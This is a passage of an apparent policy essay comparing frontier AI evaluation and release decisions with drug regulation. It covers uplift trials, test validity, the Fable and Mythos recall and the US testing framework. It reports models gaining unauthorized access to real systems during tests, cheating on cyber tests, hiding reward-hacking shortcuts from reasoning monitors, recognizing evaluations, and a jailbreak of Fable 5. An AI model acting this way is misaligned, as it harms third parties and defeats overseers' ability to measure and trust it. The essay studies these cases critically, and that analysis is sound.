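| Astra's release, September 2026 | Yes, but only as "sufficiently minimize" | No | OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI delayed the model and limited access to its cyber abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | It compared test results with the previous model's | OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI cancelled the release |
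| Anthropic's pause on general release, November 2026 | No published threshold appears to apply | No | Anthropic | Anthropic paused on its own judgment |

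## Can tests of an AI model be trusted as stand-ins for real-world harm?

Frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent events such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Testers can't count those events in a trial the way vaccine makers counted infections, so they measure surrogate endpoints, such as how well a model answers questions, breaks into practice networks or helps volunteers in a laboratory. Validating a surrogate by Prentice's criteria would require a trial that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, and nobody can run that trial for a weapon of mass destruction.

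Testers can, however, check a stand-in that is far from the real-world harm against one that is closer to it. The tests in this table get closer to the harm from top to bottom, and they usually get slower and more expensive.

| Test | What testers measure | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz benchmark | Correct answers to expert questions | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
| Expert red-teaming | How much dangerous help specialists can get from the model | Whether their plans would work, and whether novices could get the same help |
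| Simulated task | Whether the model can finish a job, such as taking over a practice network | Whether it would succeed under real conditions |
| Randomized uplift trial | Whether people with the model do better at practical work than people without it | Whether they could carry out a whole attack, and whether newer models would help more |

### Quizzes and expert exercises

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already outperform experts on quizzes about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biology. But experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. A quiz also can't test whether someone can keep cells alive in a dish.

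Some researchers have people take the quizzes with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific background and 47 with one. This approach includes the human user but still measures performance on a computer-based task.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its strongest model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Expert teams used it on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27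 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated small variations on existing work.

Anthropic calls its threshold for this kind of ability CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether 30 working days or a feasibility score of 6 would have been enough. The 15 days is also only the graders' guess at how people would have managed without the model, which a control group would have measured directly.

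### Practice networks

Hacking is easier to simulate than weapon-making because the model can do the whole job on a computer. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built progressively harder tests since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *How good is Mythos?* quotes AISI's warning that even expert-level challenges "only test specific skills in isolation". A real attack can involve dozens of steps across many computers and take experts weeks. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

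The best models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so well on AISI's cyber tasks that the tasks could no longer show the limits of either model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. METR could not establish one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. This is a serious problem for a capability threshold because a developer that wants to clear a model has to show that the model's abilities fall below the dangerous level.

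A high test score doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an argument over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That could mean Anthropic exaggerated the danger of its own model, or that people underestimated GPT-5.5.

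Some of the best evidence that these tests measure a real skill came from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models' skills worked on real systems, but four break-ins are too few to show how the models would do against a well-defended bank.

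### A randomized trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do biology in a laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers.

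Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no laboratory instructions. They had to work out how to do five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before participants started work, the investigators registered the primary endpoint, which was completing all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

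Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

This trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, though a developer could truthfully report that it found no significant uplift. The investigators had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, investigators would need about 425 people in each group, more than five times as many as this trial had.

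The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). These were one-sided tests on one of several tasks, so even the second result is weak evidence. People with AI also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the investigators tracked.

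The investigators pooled the results of all five tasks after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. FDA would normally give little weight to an analysis that a sponsor chose after its drug had failed the main test. But this analysis points towards danger and did not help the models pass, so anyone deciding whether they are safe has less reason to discount it.

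The investigators changed one success criterion after the laboratory work ended. They cut the amount of virus participants had to produce to a fifth of the original figure, because of limits on the materials they had supplied. They made the change before learning who had used AI, just as the statisticians in the remdesivir trial changed their endpoint before learning who had received the drug. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design but did not control it.

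The trial tested biology quizzes as a stand-in for practical results, much as CAST tested the suppression of extra heartbeats. Models that could outscore experts did not help many novices finish the work. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, which novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. But heavier users did no better in the cell-growing task.

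Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it helped. That is a reason to be cautious about the 27 experts' claim that they could not have finished their task without Mythos 5.2.

Even a clear success in this trial would have been far from real harm, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They add that experts have not agreed on how much uplift would be meaningful, so nobody can say whether an upper limit of 2.6 is low enough.

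### Why trials finish too late

Hong and colleagues' trial shows why Anthropic complained that stronger models appear before laboratory trials end. The investigators started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. They later added the newer GPT-5, which participants had for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they had for only the last few days. When the investigators published their results on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had already announced Claude Opus 4.6.

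A drug company can still sell its drug after waiting for a trial, but an AI developer's model may be obsolete by then. In this trial, the laboratory work alone took about twice as long as the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release.

Delay matters less when a trial finds danger. If a 2025 model clearly helped novices, a more capable successor probably would too, unless its developer had removed the ability. A finding of little uplift goes out of date much faster, as the evidence for bamlanivimab did when new variants spread. Anthropic's complaint is therefore a good argument against relying on an old trial to clear a new model, but a weaker one against running trials.

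A late trial can also help testers interpret faster tests, much as pooled drug trials help statisticians judge a surrogate. By running trials on successive models, testers could find out whether higher quiz scores go with more novices succeeding in the laboratory. They can't learn that from a single trial in which only nine people succeeded.

### How developers can understate a danger

Weak elicitation is the easiest way to make a model look harmless. A drug company that looked for side effects at a tenth of the normal dose would probably find few, and an AI developer can likewise find few dangerous abilities by testing a model with poor instructions, few tools or little time. Outsiders would then have trouble telling whether the model lacked an ability or the testers had failed to bring it out.

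This can happen without any bad intent. In a section on tests of sabotage and deception, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) warns, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures it.

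Developers can also train a model on the test questions, deliberately or because the answers are in the training data. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which leads to extra caution, but in a test of safe behaviour it makes the model look safer than it is. A model that has practised refusing 500 dangerous requests may refuse all 500 in the test and then answer a similar request that is worded differently. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview discusses the risk of "contamination or 'Goodharting'". The second term refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people start optimizing for it.

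Finally, a developer may read an ambiguous result in its own favour, because crossing a threshold can mean expensive safeguards, delays and blocked customers. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, which is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times.

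That doesn't prove Anthropic was wrong. Faster research may not produce equally fast progress in AI, and Anthropic's July revision doesn't count AI that merely offsets a slowdown. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But if Anthropic had to rule out a doubling, an estimate that might be as high as three would not be enough.

Developers sometimes choose the less convenient answer, as the precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Astra show. But outsiders learn about such decisions mainly from the company that made them.

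Safety reports may also come late. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that in 2025 Google published its safety report on the model weeks after releasing it, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". Google has since become more forthcoming. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on elicitation, outside testing and deliberate underperformance.

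Outside testers help, but they have much less power than a drug regulator. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment, which removes one conflict of interest, and had access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The FDA's reviewers can analyze a sponsor's data themselves and publish a conclusion that the sponsor dislikes.

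### How a penalty spoiled a measure

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One common problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without making it work properly. The shortcut often appears in the written reasoning, so the reasoning is a useful surrogate for what the model is doing.

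*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's report, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common over the course of training, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

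Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Under the penalty, the model took more shortcuts and hid about four times as many, but someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that it was behaving much better. Like the drugs in CAST, the penalty suppressed the warning sign without fixing the problem.

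In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any product, and the penalized model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

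### When a model recognizes a test

When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of episodes whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure comes from the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

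The 96% figure shows that testers can't assume Mythos 5.2 takes their scenarios for real life. It doesn't show that the model decided it was in a test 96% of the time, that its suspicion changed its behavior, or that it can tell tests from real work. To learn whether it can tell them apart, testers would need the same measurement from ordinary use. The model's suspicion would be almost useless for this if it raised the same question in 90% of ordinary tasks, but a very good guide if it did so in only 2%.

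Anthropic has tried to detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. It uses tools that read the model's internal activity, then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in one audit met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the model's choices changed, or by how much. The size and nature of the change matter more than how often it happens, because a model that noticed every test but behaved the same way would cause no problem.

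Testers sometimes can't tell whether a model behaved well because it was safe or because it recognized the test. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognized the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

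In summer 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested.

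AISI tried to change what Mythos 5 believed by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, so Mythos 5's bad behaviour was not simply the result of thinking that nobody could get hurt. Changing a model's belief while keeping everything else the same is much more informative than counting how often it mentions tests.

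Models can also cheat. AISI has caught models breaking the rules of its cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, when asked, they described this behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI describes one case in which it had accidentally set an impossible challenge, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. A model that finds the answer this way may score well without the skill the testers meant to measure, though breaking into the testing system is a worrying skill too. AISI warns that it may have missed some cases of cheating.

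An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and more capable models will probably be better at detecting tests. Medicine has no close equivalent. Drug trials use blinding to deal with what patients and doctors expect, but the drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial.

A larger trial doesn't fix this. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 96% of tests correctly. Testers would see dangerous behaviour in about 1.4% of episodes. With 1,000 episodes, their 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 2.3%. With 10,000, it would narrow to between 1.1% and 1.6%, but the rate in real use could still be 10%.

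## Does AI have an equivalent of emergency authorization?

When tests can't show how dangerous a model is, someone still has to decide who may use it in the meantime. American drug law has a procedure for deciding on incomplete evidence, the emergency use authorization, but AI models have no equivalent. In 2026 developers and US officials had to decide this for several models that were very good at hacking. They usually did so within days, without agreed rules.

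An American company can't sell a drug until FDA allows it, but it can release an AI model unless someone stops it. An EUA therefore lets a product out early, while a government that sees an AI emergency will usually try to hold the model back. But an AI emergency can also be a reason for early release. A model that finds security flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, so it makes sense to give it to defenders before anyone else.

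### Early access for defenders

Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

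Anthropic expected that other developers, perhaps less careful ones, would soon have similar models. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave access to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Like an EUA, the programme had a limited purpose, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

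Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. The number of flaws found is a surrogate endpoint, because software becomes safer only when someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes.

OpenAI gave access to more people. Neowin reported that its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave verified developers more freedom to use GPT-5.5 for security work, and that a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic later widened access too, and in October began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels. Limiting a model to a few partners keeps it from more attackers, but also from many people who have systems to defend.

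Neither approach can show that a model is safe for everyone. Vetted security teams have little reason to misuse it, so monitoring their use is like testing a vaccine on people who never encounter the virus. A developer can learn how useful the model is and how often its safeguards block legitimate work, but not how well those safeguards would stop a determined criminal.

### Executive Order 14409

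On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its cyber abilities.
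2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The process is voluntary, and the order says this part of it does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models. The administration said it wanted to strengthen the country's defences without stifling innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

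Under the order, a high enough score on the benchmark leads to an invitation to share the model, but the order sets no standard for what the government must find before the developer goes ahead, and no consequence if the findings are bad. Officials may have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on published questions. But they could publish the standard without the questions, much as FDA published its 50% figure for vaccines.

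### The Fable and Mythos recall

Anthropic released its next two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, a week after the order and long before the framework was due. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

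Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, barring any foreign national from using either model, even inside the United States.

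Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the threat and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

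The administration gave two reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People close to the company denied this, saying that the first call gave no details and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

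Fox Business also reported that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the executive order. If so, Anthropic's release was being tested before the test procedure was complete.

The company spent the next two weeks negotiating with officials and working on its safeguards. On June 26, according to Tech Policy Press, Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

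In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. It reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration code. The case for a recall needed this comparison as a control, because a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

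Fox Business reported a more alarming version, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic denied that the technique in Amazon's report exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, and the government has not published evidence for the stronger claim.

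Officials had some reason to act before they were sure. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts, and losing a hosted model for a few days may be a minor harm if the alternative is a wave of attacks. But the recall also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it. Although nobody could have done a full investigation in 90 minutes, asking GPT-5.5 to examine the same code would have been quick.

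Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier was built to stop that one technique, so the figure is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a new one. It also blocks ordinary programming work more often. More useful evidence comes from researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see what the recall achieved.

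### Was it legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was a strange use of the rule Commerce cited, because the rule covers military-intelligence users from certain countries and the letter covered all foreign nationals.

US law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might use a huge number of those answers to train a copy. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, since export rules treat cloud computing as a service and do not count potential access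 alone as a release. A software company sued over the order on June 23.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". It dislikes FDA-style approval, but it argues that a system set up by Congress would at least require officials to publish their reasoning and let companies appeal, neither of which the administration had to do here. Cato's claim that nobody could have expected export controls is weaker. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, officials had recently considered them because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic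 withdrew the access.

Cato also warns that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch and still lost its product three days later.

Uncertainty remained after the letter that ended the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The letter included no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

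Anthropic has proposed something closer to a published test. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it wants to score each jailbreak on four questions: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. The proposal does not yet include a threshold score that would justify taking a model offline.

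### The GPT-5.6 delay

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

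OpenAI began the limited release on June 26 with 20 partners, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's own rules did not require this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was below the Critical level for cybersecurity. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI agreed to the request but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

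CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the company had permission to release it, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview began. But *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

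That may be legally correct. But Commerce had shut down a rival's models two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit its own, so OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously. OpenAI had also been working with officials before that shutdown, so fear may not have been its main motive.

The delay was better than the recall in one respect. Officials tested the model before the public depended on it, so customers waited longer but did not lose a product they were using. However, the public did not learn what CAISI measured or what result would have prolonged the delay. "Mythos-like" is also a strange standard for the next model, since many models will eventually be like Mythos.

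### The framework that followed

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to selected companies the next day but did not let them copy it.

According to sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which a company keeps on its own or its partners' computers. It defines a covered model as one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that are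 nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

A month later, some of the people expected to follow the rules still found them unclear. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The framework also has no process for publicly reporting accidents that models cause before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

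The White House had still not published the document on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the secrecy was "baffling". At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, this one on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

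The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) supports the order's goals but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already handle classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because nobody can currently tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

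FDA also writes and applies its own standards, so combining the two jobs isn't necessarily a mistake. But FDA publishes its guidance, its outside advisers often vote in public, and its reviewers' objections to aducanumab and Elevidys became public. The NSA's process has none of these checks, which makes the case for an independent assessor much stronger.

### How these measures compare with an EUA

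| Feature | EUA | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable and Mythos recall, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 delay, June 2026 | White House framework, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Published test | Yes, "may be effective" and benefits outweigh risks | No | No | No | No, the benchmark is classified |
| Stated scope | A named product and use | Defensive work by selected partners | All foreign nationals, in practice everyone | 20 partners at first | Closed models with loosely defined abilities |
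| Conditions | Warnings, the right to refuse, safety monitoring | Defensive use only | A licence, later replaced by three commitments | Government approval of each customer | Secure storage and access logs during review |
| Duty to collect evidence | Side effects, but not necessarily effectiveness | Anthropic promised a public report | None stated | None stated, though CAISI ran tests | No public incident reports |
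| How it can end | FDA can revoke it | Anthropic can withdraw access | Commerce lifted the controls but can reimpose them | OpenAI released the model after talks with officials | Unpublished |
| Reasons given | FDA must publish them | Anthropic published its own | A confidential letter, which the press obtained | Mostly through unnamed sources | The order states its purpose, but the framework is secret |

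Mythos Preview comes closest to an EUA, although a company ran the programme. The government's actions resemble revoking an EUA more than issuing one, except that no authorization had been issued in the first place. FDA could explain why hydroxychloroquine no longer met the legal test because the law set one and the agency had recorded in March what it believed. Commerce had never published a finding that Fable 5 was safe enough, so it had nothing to compare Amazon's report with.

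Like an emergency use authorization, early access to a model can leave the main question unanswered. In the GPT-5.6 preview, for example, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. A small group of approved customers could help much more with the second question than the first.

### When a rival's release counts as an emergency

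Developers have also written exceptions into their own rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each relax theirs if their rivals are less careful. Like emergency clauses, these exceptions allow a developer to meet a lower standard when circumstances change, though the companies don't use that term.

The argument for such clauses is that holding back a dangerous ability does little good once everyone can get it elsewhere. Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend Fable 5, convincingly, because it had checked what other models could do. The reasoning is less convincing as a general rule. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting dangerous help from one company's model. If a second company releases a model with the same weakness, and the two chances are independent, the attacker's overall chance rises to 19%, even though neither model is worse than the other.

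Under the AI clauses, a rival's product is a reason to lower the normal standard, whereas under EUA law, an adequate, approved alternative is a reason to keep it.

OpenAI's version does include some protections. The company must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risks, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI makes these judgments itself, while losing customers to the competitor it is judging. The clause also has no expiry date, so OpenAI has no deadline for restoring the old safeguards.

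### What can be recalled

FDA can accept weaker evidence for an EUA partly because it can revoke one. Whether that reasoning works for AI depends on how a developer releases its model. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on computers that it or its partners controlled, so it could cut off every user within hours. It could not cut off users by nationality, because it didn't know their nationalities. If developers verify users before an emergency, as the trusted-access programmes do, officials can order a much narrower recall. Mythos 5 returned first because the government could name the organizations allowed to use it.

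Even a complete recall can't undo everything. An attacker who has used a model to find a flaw still knows about the flaw, and a laboratory that has collected the model's answers can still train on them.

A model can't be recalled once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, usually after removing any safeguards they dislike. Commerce could shut down Fable 5 with a letter, but it could not do the same to open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework was never meant for these models, because it relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government.

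The framework also excludes American open models and disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. That disclaimer is sensible, since a restriction could not retrieve copies already downloaded. But that is also a strong reason to review an open model before its developer publishes the weights.

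## How well does the drug-approval model fit frontier AI?

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the largest AI projects and could revoke their licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, gave similar advice. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus recalls that his most urgent suggestion was to test models before release, perhaps by weighing risks and benefits as the FDA does. Nothing came of it at the time, but in 2026 several leaders of AI companies asked for something similar.

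People use "an FDA for AI" to mean anything from a reporting rule to a full licensing system. FDA's distinguishing feature is that a drug stays off the market by default until the agency approves it. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) works out what that default would involve for AI. Under his scheme, which covers only the largest projects, a developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deploying the finished model, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. The first approval has a rough equivalent in medicine, since a company needs FDA's permission to begin testing a new drug on people.

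Salvador acknowledges several difficulties. Developers might deploy models without permission, and the regulator would need a quick way to approve harmless models. It would also have to define "ready for deployment" and find tests that reliably measure it. Defining and measuring readiness are the hardest problems, because developers haven't managed either for their own thresholds.

### Where the comparison is weak

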